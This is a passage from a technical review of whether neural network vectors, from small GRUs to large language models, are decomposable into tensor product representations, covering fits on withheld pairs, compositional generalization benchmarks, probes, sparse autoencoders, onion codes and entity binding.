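The columns of F are the filler vectors, the columns of R are the role vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The L<sub>2,1</sub> norm takes the length of each row of a matrix and adds up the lengths:

‖M‖<sub>2,1</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> √(Σ<sub>j</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>²)

For two one-hot fillers, the rows of F are [1, 0] and [0, 1], and the norm is 1 + 1 = 2. If both fillers used only the first dimension, the rows would be [1, 1] and [0, 0], and the norm would fall to √2, or about 1.41. (A penalty on the sum of squares would be 2 in both cases.) The fit therefore lowers the norm by packing its fillers into few dimensions, as long as it can still reproduce the network's vectors. Packing makes the fillers overlap, and the fit can use these overlaps to infer a missing pair.

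The table gives accuracies on the pairs set aside for choosing λ, with and without the penalty:

| Vectors | Unseen pairs | Baseline | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, copying | 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| GRU, interleaving | 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Bottleneck transformer, interleaving | 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-27b, periods | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, periods | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
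| OLMo-2-13B, periods | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS, code | 2 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

The multi-layer perceptrons, the standard transformers and the three language tasks in GPT-OSS reached 1.00 without any penalty. For the period vectors, fits without the penalty got no list right, while fits with it scored 0.86 to 0.90 on whole lists. If errors on the five nouns are independent, that corresponds to about 97% or 98% on each noun. An ordinary fit to these models evidently finds something close to a free table, even when a systematic solution is available.

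The penalty helps the fit find structure in the target network's vectors, but it doesn't create that structure. It favours systematic solutions over tables that match the familiar pairs equally well, and McCoy and colleagues chose λ for its success on withheld pairs. They then tested the fit on other withheld pairs, whose true vectors come from the target network. If those vectors had no relation to the rest, a preference for few dimensions could not make the predictions correct.

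The penalty doesn't measure how much of each pair's vector follows the common rule. A word in a given position might contribute a systematic part and a part specific to that pair, and the decoder could identify the word from the systematic part alone. Measuring R² on withheld pairs would be more informative here than counting correct outputs.

The penalty applies to the fillers and roles but not to W, so halving the filler vectors and doubling W would lower the penalty without reducing the number of dimensions used or changing the output. How well the penalty works must therefore depend partly on the details of training, and a low score may reflect a poor search.

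### The two exceptions

Arithmetic in GPT-OSS is the clearer exception. Even with the best penalty, accuracy with two unseen numbers was 0.43, below the baseline of 0.50. The proper baseline is somewhat higher, because swapping the two factors of a product leaves the answer unchanged. Yet when researchers edited the vectors to replace one number with another, the model gave the right answer 97.8% of the time. We would expect both results if each number contributes a stable vector in each position but its vectors in different positions are unrelated.

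But there are less interesting explanations. The problems contain only 19 different numbers, from −9 to 9, and the fit's training data left out six of them at each position. For six-letter lists, it left out only one of the 26 letters at each position, so the fit for the numbers had far fewer pairs per position to learn from. The vectors for the 19 numbers might also be linearly independent, in which case the pairs in the training data would not determine the missing ones.

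The other exception is the standard transformer that interleaves letters, which scored 1.00 on the pairs used for tuning but did not beat the baseline on the test pairs. McCoy and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The tuning set contained only two withheld pairs, B in second position and E in fifth, so a perfect score on it may be weak evidence about A, C, D and F.

### Compositional vectors without compositional behaviour

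Networks have often failed on filler-role combinations missing from their training, which one would not expect if they combined fillers and roles by a general rule. Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, the task of turning commands into actions, in 2018 to test this. In one version, the training data contain "jump" only by itself but include all kinds of longer commands for the other verbs, and the network then has to carry out "jump twice" or "run and jump". The recurrent networks of the time did badly on such recombinations. Small transformers trained from scratch still fail, and those in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) got no test commands right under any of four training schedules.

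In COGS, which Kim and Linzen published in 2020, a network must produce the meaning of an English sentence. For example, it may have to interpret "hedgehog" as an object after seeing it only as a subject, so the filler-role pair is new to the network itself. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), 18 of the 21 kinds of test in COGS combine known words with known structures in this way, and the other three require new structures. Transformers originally scored 96% to 99% on familiar combinations and 16% to 35% on new ones, as *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) recounts.

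Specialized methods have since come close to perfect scores on both benchmarks, but *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) points out that they rely on extra training data or on architectures that nobody has shown to work elsewhere. Unfamiliar structures remain harder than unfamiliar words. The parser in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) scores 100% on all 18 word tests in COGS, but 0% on the test that moves a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject.

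General-purpose language models do fairly well after fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on several benchmarks, both by imitation of correct answers and by rewards for correct final outputs. The models scored 81% to 84% on COGS and 69% to 79% on a SCAN test with new uses of "turn left", but only 12% to 23% on a SCAN test with longer sequences. Rewards worked a little better than imitation. The models trained by imitation often made mistakes that reproduced structures from the training data.

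Those two models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. But Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, still describe current models as unreliable at composing familiar skills, even though they can solve superhuman tasks. They propose a harness, a program that controls what each call to the model receives. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks, and its improvement carried over to tasks 2 to 64 times longer much better with a suitable harness than without one. The harness breaks a long task into pieces of a familiar kind, so the network has less recombining to do.

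McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks might develop compositional vectors only for the combinations they encounter in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early method that stores one vector per word in a lookup table. After training, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen". But if "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place, even if the regularity held for other words. They offer this as a thought experiment and leave open whether it applies to networks that compute their vectors instead of looking them up.

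A network may also fail because of how it processes its vectors. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to draw a blurred spot at given coordinates. The input was perfectly systematic, with the horizontal and vertical coordinates encoded separately. Training covered every value of each coordinate but left out the combinations in the middle of the image. When given those combinations, the networks drew several spots, superimposing images they had memorized for each coordinate.

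A theory by Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, helps explain how this can happen. They analysed kernel models, which approximate some neural networks and are easier to study mathematically. For an input with two components, such a model's output on the training data has the form

f(x) = f<sub>1</sub>(z<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(z<sub>2</sub>) + f<sub>12</sub>(z<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>2</sub>)

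Suppose the correct output is 8, and during training the model produces it as 3 + 3 + 2, where the 2 is memorized for that specific combination. A new combination that should also give 8 has no such term, so the model outputs only 6. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak, and they found similar behaviour in deep networks for images.

Withheld pairs could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would have to train a target network on lists that never have, say, C in third position, and then fit a TPR to its vectors. If the network's own vectors for lists with C in third position were far from the fit's predictions, but the decoder worked when given the predicted vectors, the lookup-table explanation would be right. If the decoder failed on the predicted vectors too, it would be at least part of the problem.

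Either way, the variety of the training data should matter. In the image experiments of *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations. Training on a greater variety of combinations helped, but adding more examples of the same combinations was not enough. Large language models learn from text in which common nouns occur in almost every position, which may be why their vectors for such nouns are systematic. The tests on withheld pairs did not measure how these models represent a word that appears in only one position in their training text.

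## Evidence from probes, sparse features and networks that use other codes

Most researchers who study the vectors of language models train probes to read one piece of information out of each vector, such as the subject of a sentence. McCoy and colleagues call this approach decoding. They call their own approach encoding because it requires a TPR to reproduce the whole vector.

A probe can decode every constituent from a vector even when the vector is not a sum of separate contributions from each constituent. Suppose x and y are each independently equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a network represents them as [x, y, xy]. A probe can read x from the first number and y from the second without error. But no sum of a contribution from x and a contribution from y explains any of the variance in the third number, so the best such sum for the whole vector has an R² of 2/3. A successful probe therefore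 shows that a vector contains some information about a constituent, but the rest of the vector might not split into separate contributions.

### Linear probes as unbinding

A linear probe computes a score for each possible answer, using a weighted sum of the vector's numbers plus a constant, and picks the highest. Zhang and McCoy showed that one can calculate such a probe from a fitted TPR without training it:

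1. Subtract b from the network's vector and apply an approximate inverse of W, which recovers the TPR.
2. Multiply by the unbinding vector u<sub>j</sub>, which leaves the filler of role j.
3. Take the dot product of this filler with every filler vector in the vocabulary.

The steps combine into a single matrix of weights,

W<sub>probe</sub> = F(u<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>⊗I)W<sup>+</sup>

where the rows of F are the filler vectors, I is the identity matrix and W<sup>+</sup> is the approximate inverse. The constant is −W<sub>probe</sub>b.

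In the earlier example with A = [1, 2] and B = [3, 1], unbinding the first position of AB gave [1, 2]. This vector has a dot product of 5 with both A and B, even though it equals A, because B is longer. If we scale both filler vectors to length 1, the dot products become 2.24 with A and 1.58 with B, and the probe correctly identifies A.

Zhang and McCoy compared the calculated probes with trained ones. For sentences in EmbeddingGemma, the calculated probes identified the subject, verb and object at least 99.8% of the time. On ModernBERT, they identified 90% of subjects, compared with 99% for the trained probe. For GRUs that reverse lists, both kinds of probe identified the last symbol every time, but the trained probe identified the first symbol only 58.7% of the time and the calculated one 57.3%. The fit thus predicted where a linear probe would fail as well as where it would succeed.

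The calculated probes for different roles all use the same filler vectors. Zhang and McCoy take this as a sign that trained probes also draw on shared structure. This evidence is weaker than the tests on withheld pairs, because the inverse of W could map even unrelated pair vectors back to the right fillers.

### Sparse features as filler-role pairs

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned collection. Its first layer computes how active each feature is and sets negative values to zero. Its second layer adds up the active features to reconstruct the vector. Researchers usually train it without specifying the features, then try to work out what each one represents.

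Zhang and McCoy derived a sparse autoencoder from a TPR by making one feature for each filler-role pair, such as actor-as-subject. The feature's activity is the calculated probe's score for that filler in that role. On their sentences with 77 nouns and five verbs, this gives 77 + 5 + 77 = 159 features. They compared the result with autoencoders trained in a standard way, which keep only the most active features for each vector. The table also includes the R² of the underlying TPR fits:

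| Model | Trained autoencoder | Autoencoder derived from TPR | TPR fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980 | 0.929 | 0.940 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.989 | 0.968 | 0.916 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979 | 0.916 | 0.900 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.993 | 0.705 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.644 |

The derived autoencoders have an average R² of 0.96, but for the three language models they reproduce far more of the variation than the TPRs they came from. A high autoencoder score therefore doesn't show that the TPR fits well. For OLMo-2, the autoencoder's R² is 0.98, while the TPR misses 36% of the variation. The gap probably arises because the autoencoder receives the network's actual vector, whereas the TPR receives only the three words. If a particular combination of words shifts the vector along one of the autoencoder's directions, the autoencoder can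 copy the shift without representing what caused it. A comparison with 159 arbitrary directions would show how much of the 0.96 depends on the TPR.

Zhang and McCoy also measured how often a feature was more active when its word filled its role than when it did not. The derived features scored between 95% and 99.98%, and the trained ones between 73% and 98%. This is better evidence that a feature can correspond to a filler-role pair, although the autoencoders were trained without information about the pairs. The derived features also need not be sparse. In the example with A and B, the feature for B in first position has a positive score even when A is in that position, because the two filler vectors overlap.

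### A tensor product probe for Othello

Lee and colleagues built the tensor product into their Othello probe. They studied OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that other researchers had trained on 20 million games, written as lists of moves with no mention of a board. Linear probes can still read the state of every square from the network's vectors if the states are labeled "empty", "current player" and "opponent" rather than "empty", "black" and "white".

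The probe by Lee and colleagues maps the network's vector to a matrix B and then scores each combination of square s and state c:

score = r<sub>s</sub><sup>T</sup>Bf<sub>c</sub>

Here r<sub>s</sub> is the square's vector and f<sub>c</sub> is the state's. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the 192 separate directions, and is just as accurate.

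This accuracy does not establish that OthelloGPT has shared structure, as the artificial vectors with random codes showed. The geometry of the square vectors is more informative. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are also its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between two squares explain 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are, compared with 24% for a probe fitted to random codes for the same games. The form of the probe and the statistics of Othello therefore account for part of the geometry, but probably not all.

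Lee and colleagues also tested whether compressing the 192 directions without a tensor product would work as well. They used singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a matrix with fewer dimensions, and the resulting probe was only 85% accurate with the same number of parameters. The comparison somewhat favours the tensor product, because its matrix B has 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions while the compressed probe had 80, and because only the tensor product probe was trained directly for accuracy.

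Finally, they edited the vectors to change one or more squares and checked which moves OthelloGPT then predicted as legal. These edits produced almost no errors, but edits along the 192 separate directions worked about as well, so this test does not favour shared structure either. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT itself uses a TPR.

### A probe that outputs bound pairs

In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) translated the vectors of language models into a code they had designed. They gave each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 entries, each 1 or −1, and bound two concepts by multiplying matching entries, as in Multiply-Add-Permute. Multiplying the product by either concept's vector unbinds the other, because every entry multiplied by itself is 1. For example, if "Mexico" is [1, −1, 1, −1] and "peso" is [1, 1, −1, −1], their product is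 [1, −1, −1, 1], and multiplying that by "Mexico" returns "peso".

Bronzini and colleagues gave incomplete analogies, such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", to six models ranging from GPT-2-medium, with 355 million parameters, to Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion. They combined the last token's vectors from the later half of the layers, then trained a three-layer network to turn the result into a code for both complete pairs, Denmark with krone and Mexico with peso.

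For the best model, the predicted codes had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the correct ones (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction), compared with about 0.5 when the researchers shuffled the input vectors. The missing word was the probe's first choice in 83% of cases on average. In 76%, the probe recovered exactly the missing word and its partner, ranging from 60% for GPT-2 to 85% for Llama 3.1. On mathematical analogies, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", the probe recovered no concepts about 90% of the time in the two models with a reported breakdown.

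These results provide little evidence about how the language models bind concepts. The researchers chose the binding rule, and their translating network is nonlinear and has 55 to 71 million parameters, so it could take separate information about "Mexico" and "peso" and multiply the two itself. It might not even need information about "peso". The test analogies were worded differently from the training ones but used the same word pairs, so the network could have learned that Mexico's currency is the peso and supplied the answer. The results for Llama 4 Scout give some support to this explanation, because the model predicted the correct next word only 8% of the time, yet the probe did very well on it. Bronzini and colleagues instead suggest that the model represents the answer but often fails to output it, for example because it predicts a space first. Withholding some word pairs from the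 probe's training would help to separate the two explanations.

### Networks that store position as magnitude

Small recurrent networks are a harder case for TPRs. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat lists of up to nine symbols from a vocabulary of 30. The smallest networks, with 48 units, repeated 95% of lists correctly, and those with 128 or more were essentially perfect.

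The researchers first looked for a separate subspace, or group of directions, for each position. If they found one, they could copy its contents from one list's vector to another's and thereby change the symbol there. They then tried the same with subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Finally, they tried adding the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled by an amount that depended on the position. The table gives the accuracy of each edit for networks of different sizes:

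| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the subspace of a position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Copy the subspaces of neighbouring pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add a scaled difference | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The rows are not equally demanding, since the first kind of edit usually changed several symbols at once and the others changed one. Still, only the scaled differences worked in the smallest networks. Csordás and colleagues concluded that these networks encode a symbol's position by the size of its contribution rather than its direction. The gates of a small GRU close gradually as it reads the list, so each new symbol enters the vector with less weight. The researchers call this an onion representation because the decoder has to remove the largest contribution before it can read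 the next.

In the simplest version, which they also built as a toy model, each symbol's contribution is γ times as large as it would be one position earlier. We can write this as a TPR in which all role vectors are multiples of a single vector r:

f<sub>1</sub>⊗r + f<sub>2</sub>⊗γr + f<sub>3</sub>⊗γ²r = (f<sub>1</sub> + γf<sub>2</sub> + γ²f<sub>3</sub>)⊗r

This is still a sum of filler-role products, but linear unbinding fails. An unbinding vector u for the first position would need r·u = 1 to return the first filler and γ(r·u) = 0 to remove the second, which is impossible.

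Suppose the symbols are X = [1, 0] and Y = [0, 1], and γ is 0.4, the value in the toy model. If we leave out r, the four lists of length two are:

| List | Vector | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|
| XX | [1.4, 0] | X |
| XY | [1, 0.4] | Y |
| YX | [0.4, 1] | X |
| YY | [0, 1.4] | Y |

Every list has its own vector, so no information is lost. But the four points lie on a line, and the second symbol alternates along it, so a linear probe for that symbol can get at most three of the four right. A decoder that works in steps can recover both symbols. For XY, the first number is larger, so the first symbol is X. Subtracting [1, 0] leaves [0, 0.4], so the second is Y. The method also works for longer lists because γ is below 0.5, which keeps the later contributions combined smaller than the current one.

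The GRUs can do this subtraction because they receive each symbol they output as their next input. With 64 units, a linear probe recovered only 1% of whole lists from the vector, while a probe that removed symbols one at a time recovered 97%. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size without this feedback, a linear probe recovered 89%. The decoder thus influenced the code, as in the experiments with digit lists.

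### How well TPRs account for these networks

Csordás and colleagues present their result as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode every concept as a direction. The result is still compatible with the idea that constituents combine by addition. Their successful edit is a form of constituent surgery, since it subtracts one symbol's contribution, adds another's and leaves the other positions alone. An onion code also has systematic binding, because a symbol contributes the same filler vector in every position, only scaled differently. In the real networks, each unit can have its own scale for each position, so the code is an instance of entry-by-entry binding and therefore of a linearly transformed TPR.

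The failure to find separate subspaces is also weaker evidence against TPRs than it looks. The method of Csordás and colleagues required orthogonal subspaces for different positions, whereas exact unbinding requires only linearly independent role vectors. A TPR with non-orthogonal roles could fail the first edit in the table even if a linear probe could read every position.

Zhang and McCoy replied to this work in 2026, arguing that TPRs can capture such codes. They pointed out that linear probes could not fully recover some symbols from their own GRUs and LSTMs, although fitted TPRs reached nearly perfect substitution accuracy.

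The probe results suggest that these GRUs may also use something like an onion code. In the reversing GRUs, linear probes were perfect for the last two symbols of the input, which the decoder writes first, and became steadily less accurate towards the first symbol, which it writes last. In the copying GRUs, the probes were most accurate for the first symbols. In both tasks, the symbols the decoder needed soonest were the easiest to read, as one would expect if they made the largest contributions.

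But Zhang and McCoy's networks had 256 units, and a linear code for their lists needed at most 114 dimensions. In the networks of Csordás and colleagues, which had only 48 or 64 units, a linear code for 30 symbols in nine positions would need up to 261 dimensions. Zhang and McCoy's reply is mathematically sound, but they did not test networks with so few units relative to the dimensions a linear code could need.

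Zhang and McCoy's derivation of linear probes assumes independent role vectors, and an onion code violates that assumption. A TPR can therefore describe both the networks where linear probes work and those where they fail. Its general form doesn't predict which will happen, so researchers have to measure the geometry of the role vectors.

It is unclear how common such codes are in larger networks. An onion code suits a list that the network reads out in a fixed order, but not information it needs to access in any order. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suggest that large language models might face a similar pressure, since these models must represent a huge number of features in comparatively short vectors.

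### Linking entities to attributes

Language models also have to bind pieces of information from different places in a text. After reading "Ann loves pie and Tim loves jam", for example, a model can answer who loves pie. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that models do this with binding identifiers. The vectors at "Ann" and "pie" each contain a component that marks the first pair, and the vectors at "Tim" and "jam" each contain one that marks the second. To answer the question, the model selects the entity whose identifier matches that of "pie".

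Randomly chosen vectors did not work as identifiers, but vectors between or beyond two working identifiers often did. Models could reliably distinguish identifiers only when they were far enough apart. The confusion between close identifiers resembles the crosstalk between similar role vectors in a TPR.

Unlike an ordinary role, an identifier can be added to the word's vector. Addition works only because each word has a vector at its own token. Adding all four vectors into a single sum would lose the links between the words, which is the binding problem.

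Mathematically, though, an added identifier is a special case of a linearly transformed TPR. If we append a 1 to both the filler vector f and the role vector r, their tensor product contains f, r and the products of their entries, and the linear map W can keep f + r and discard the rest. The search for a matching identifier also resembles linear attention, with identifiers as keys and words as values. Binding identifiers are therefore best seen as a variant of the TPR account in which the tokens help keep pairs apart.

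Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten tasks and found that they combine three ways of retrieving bound entities. A positional mechanism finds an entity by its place in the order of pairs. It worked well for the first and last pairs but became unreliable in the middle. The models supplemented it with a lexical mechanism, which finds "Ann" through its partner "pie", and a reflexive mechanism, which uses a direct pointer to "Ann".

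The first two mechanisms have natural counterparts in a TPR. "Ann" could have both the role "first entity" and the role "partner of pie", and a sum over both sets of roles would still be a TPR. The direct pointer fits less well, because it picks out the filler itself rather than a position in a structure. The mixture is evidence against a single role scheme explaining how a model retrieves information, but it does not rule out TPRs as a description of the vectors. Two models could have vectors of the same form but use different parts of them to answer the same question.

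## Whether an imperfect fit means approximate decomposability or integration

Nearly every fit to a trained network leaves some variation unexplained. For sentences that follow a single template, fitted TPRs miss 6% to 10% of the variation in embedding models' vectors and 26% to 36% in language models' vectors. If the networks don't use this remainder, they can be decomposed into constituents for most practical purposes. If they depend on it, the constituents account for only some of what the networks represent.

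### Four readings of the remainder

Apart from rounding, a trained language model computes the same vector every time it reads the same sentence. The remainder that the fit leaves unexplained is therefore a fixed function of the sentence, and it is noise only in the sense that it varies irregularly across sentences and nothing later in the network uses it. There may also be a remainder because the researchers chose the wrong roles, or because the constituents are real but vary a little from one occurrence to the next, which would make the structure only approximately symbolic. Or particular combinations of words may have effects beyond those of their constituents, and the network may need those effects.

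| Reading | What the remainder consists of | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Irregular variation that the network ignores | Deleting it, or swapping in the remainder of another sentence, changes nothing |
| Wrong roles | Contributions of single constituents in positions that the researchers did not define | A better role scheme removes it, including on new sentences |
| Approximate symbols | Slight variation in each constituent's vector | It lies close to the directions of the constituents, causes occasional errors, and shrinks in larger or better-trained networks |
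| Working interaction | Effects of particular combinations | Deleting it damages behaviour in specific ways, mainly where a word's meaning depends on its neighbours |

Noise is a good explanation for what a TPR fit misses in some cases. When Zhang and McCoy fitted a TPR to a simple recurrent network that reverses lists, the fit missed 17% of the variation, but the network's decoder still produced all 5,000 test lists correctly from the fitted vectors. The fit to a network of the same design that copies lists missed only 1.5%, so the size of the remainder can differ greatly between networks without affecting the output.

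The poor fits to networks that alphabetize lists could result from choosing the wrong roles, but the remainder for "the actor will see the chef" and similar sentences could not, because it comes from particular combinations of words. Only roles defined in terms of the other words could reduce that remainder, and such roles would describe an interaction between words.

Zhang and McCoy offer an explanation for the imperfect fit that suits the approximate-symbols reading. In a fitted TPR, each filler-role pair is either present or absent, whereas a sparse autoencoder can give each feature a continuous weight. A network might represent "actor" as subject at 90% strength in one sentence and 70% in another. The remainder would then lie along the same directions as the constituents. The autoencoders derived from TPRs reproduced far more of the language models' variation than the TPRs did, which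 suggests that much of the remainder lies along directions the fit already uses. However, if the strength of "actor" depends on the verb and object, the variation in strength is also an interaction. The two readings then differ only over whether the network uses that variation.

Researchers could test whether the language model uses the remainder by adding the remainder from one sentence to the fitted vector for another and letting the model continue the text. Suppose the remainder for "the doctor will call the lawyer" encodes that a lawsuit is probable. Adding it to the vector for a different sentence should then make legal words more likely. If the remainder is noise, the model's predictions should hardly change. Constituent surgery comes close to this test because the edited vector keeps the old remainder. But McCoy and colleagues counted correct answers, and a slight shift in the model's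 predictions would rarely make a correct answer wrong.

### The decoder that did better on fitted vectors

The most surprising result about the remainder is that, for the complex sentences in the period study, decoders did better with fitted vectors than with real ones. The decoder that McCoy and colleagues trained for the middle layer of GPT-OSS got 71% of new sentences right from the real period vectors and 96% right from fitted vectors with bidirectional roles, which it had never received in training. The decoders for the other language models also did better with fitted vectors, often by a large margin.

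McCoy and colleagues regard this as direct support for Smolensky's limitivism. They argue that a decoder trained only on real vectors would not have learned to rely on symbolic structure unless those vectors contained it in some sense. Because the decoder does better with the TPR, which realizes this structure exactly, they conclude that the real vectors realize it only approximately.

Denoising alone would produce the same result. Suppose one number in the vector is 1 when the subject is "spy" and −1 when it is "poet", but the rest of the sentence raises it by 2 in a quarter of cases and lowers it by 2 in another quarter. For "spy" the number is then 3, 1, 1 or −1, and for "poet" it is 1, −1, −1 or −3. A decoder does best by answering "spy" whenever the number is positive, which is right 75% of the time. A fit to these data gives each word its average, 1 or −1, and the same decoder is right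 100% of the time on these averages, whatever causes the shifts and whether or not the network uses them for something else.

The fitted vector also has an unfair advantage, because the researchers compute it from the words of the sentence rather than from the network's vector. If GPT-OSS's vector at the period no longer encoded an adjective, the fitted vector would still include it. No calculation from the network's vector alone can give an ideal decoder more information than that vector already does. The extra 25 percentage points must therefore come from information that the fit took from the words, from shortcomings of the trained decoder, or from both.

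A fairer test would rebuild the TPR from the network's own vector. Researchers could read out each role's filler with the probes that Zhang and McCoy calculate from a fit, then bind those fillers to their roles again. If the decoder did much better with the rebuilt vectors, the exact structure would be recoverable from what GPT-OSS computed. If accuracy stayed near 71%, the gain most likely came from the words that the researchers supplied. Among the decoder's errors, words in the wrong positions would suggest imprecise binding, and missing adjectives would suggest that the model had discarded them.

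The result is some evidence against working interaction. If the remainder had contained regular effects that helped to identify the words, a decoder trained on 200,000 sentences should have learned to use them, and removing them should have lowered its accuracy. Its accuracy rose instead. This evidence is limited because, as with the simpler sentences, the decoder only had to name the words.

Denoising and limitivism can both be true. McCoy and colleagues leave open which limit is relevant, and their candidates include less noise, more training, larger networks and higher numerical precision. If the limit is the removal of noise, limitivism is easy to satisfy, because any mixture of signal and noise approaches the signal as the noise disappears. If the limit is network size or training, limitivism is a much stronger claim, but testing it requires more than one model.

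They also argue from the edits inside GPT-OSS, which succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. In their view, a true symbol system would have responded correctly every time. This standard seems too strict, because GPT-OSS's accuracy on unedited inputs averages between 92% and 95% over the six tasks. If the edits were spread evenly over the tasks and included inputs the model normally gets wrong, its ordinary mistakes could account for more than half of the failed edits.

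### Simon's criterion

*Complex systems* (2011), a commentary on the work of Simon, calls a system decomposable if its behaviour is the sum of the independent behaviours of its parts. A TPR fits this description literally, because its pairs only add up. For a sentence with subject s, verb v and object o, we can write the network's vector as

x(s, v, o) = b + S(s) + V(v) + O(o) + I(s, v, o)

The TPR can match the first four terms but not I, the joint effect of particular words. So the size of I roughly corresponds to ε, the bound on heat flow between rooms in Simon's building.

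For sentences with a fixed template, the variation in I is 6% to 11% of the variation in the separate contributions in embedding models, and 35% to 55% in language models. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) attributes near-decomposability to interactions that differ by orders of magnitude. By that standard, only the embedding models roughly qualify as nearly decomposable.

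Behavioural evidence suggests that the representation is closer to decomposable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that researchers need behavioural data to work out a plausible mechanism, and that they should not treat a network's inner workings as a separate subject. GPT-OSS performed almost as well when fitted vectors replaced its own representation of the input. Little of what the fit leaves out therefore affects the answers, and the representation is nearly decomposable for these tasks. The two measurements do not conflict, because they cover different vectors and inputs, but they show that a model can count as nearly decomposable by one measure and not by another.

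Simon hoped that the connections cutting across a system's parts would be the less important ones, but in a network a small remainder can matter more than a large one. His criterion also describes how a system changes over time, so it doesn't directly apply to a single, static vector. The closest equivalent is to follow the constituents from layer to layer. Researchers could replace the subject in an early layer and check whether, ten layers later, only the subject's term had changed or the verb's and object's terms had changed too.

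### Interactions hidden in the roles

A small error in the fit is evidence that constituents interact weakly only if the roles are simple. A role can describe a constituent's surroundings as well as its position, and any interaction the roles describe no longer appears as error.

In the extreme case, each role would list everything else in the structure. The role of Q in Q M Z would be "first, before M and Z", and the role of M would be "second, between Q and Z". No other string would contain Q or M in the same role. With long enough vectors, a fit could then exactly match any network, even one that gave every string an arbitrary vector and had no reusable constituents.

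The arithmetic roles for GPT-OSS are a partial example of this. They record whether a number is negative and which operators have occurred so far. In 7 + 6 × 3, the 6 is the second number and follows a plus sign, while in 7 × 6 + 3 it is the second number and follows a multiplication sign. These are different roles, so the 6 can make a different contribution in each problem. McCoy and colleagues included the operators because the order of operations affects the structure of the calculation. This is sensible, but it means that changing an operator also changes the terms for all later numbers, so the interaction between numbers and operators is built into the roles.

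The number of roles is a poor guide to how much interaction a scheme absorbs. The arithmetic scheme has only 185 roles and the code scheme has 3,771, mostly because each role in the code scheme combines two of 99 basic positions. A combined role depends on where the words are, not on which words they are. In the language tasks, for example, replacing "poet" with "pilot" would leave the term for "tall" unchanged.

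Some of the 99 basic positions for code depend on particular words. The role of a token in the body of a function includes the function's name, which is either "change" or "alter". Swapping the names would therefore give every token in both bodies a new role.

To measure the hidden interaction between numbers and operators, researchers could remove the operators from the roles, refit the arithmetic vectors with everything else unchanged, and see how much accuracy drops. A fit with simple roles and a slightly larger remainder may be better evidence of decomposability than a nearly perfect fit with elaborate roles.

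### Constituents without places

A TPR identifies constituents without assigning them to particular units. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, this is decomposition without localization, at least to units. Constituents may still be localized in a looser sense, for example to a direction in the vector space or, in GPT-OSS, to a set of tokens.

Such a network is arguably an integrated system, because its parts seem to depend heavily on how they are organized. Each unit can help represent every constituent, so removing the units for "cats" would also affect the other words. Researchers could reliably move an adjective in GPT-OSS only by making consistent changes to the vectors of many tokens. In arithmetic, a number's contribution also depends on the operators before it.

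Shared units are weak evidence for integration, though, because whether parts share units depends on the choice of coordinates. In the sum-and-difference code, for instance, a linear map can give each letter its own unit. Parts are integrated in Bechtel's sense when they influence one another, and a linear map cannot remove an influence such as the product in the vector [x, y, xy]. By this test, most of the networks trained on lists show little integration that affects their output. The period vectors of the language models show more integration, but nobody has established that the models use it.

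Integration also comes in degrees. A network whose constituents interact somewhat could be integrated in Bechtel's moderate sense, in which components keep their own tasks. The successful edits are hard to reconcile with the holistic extreme, in which no part makes a separable contribution.

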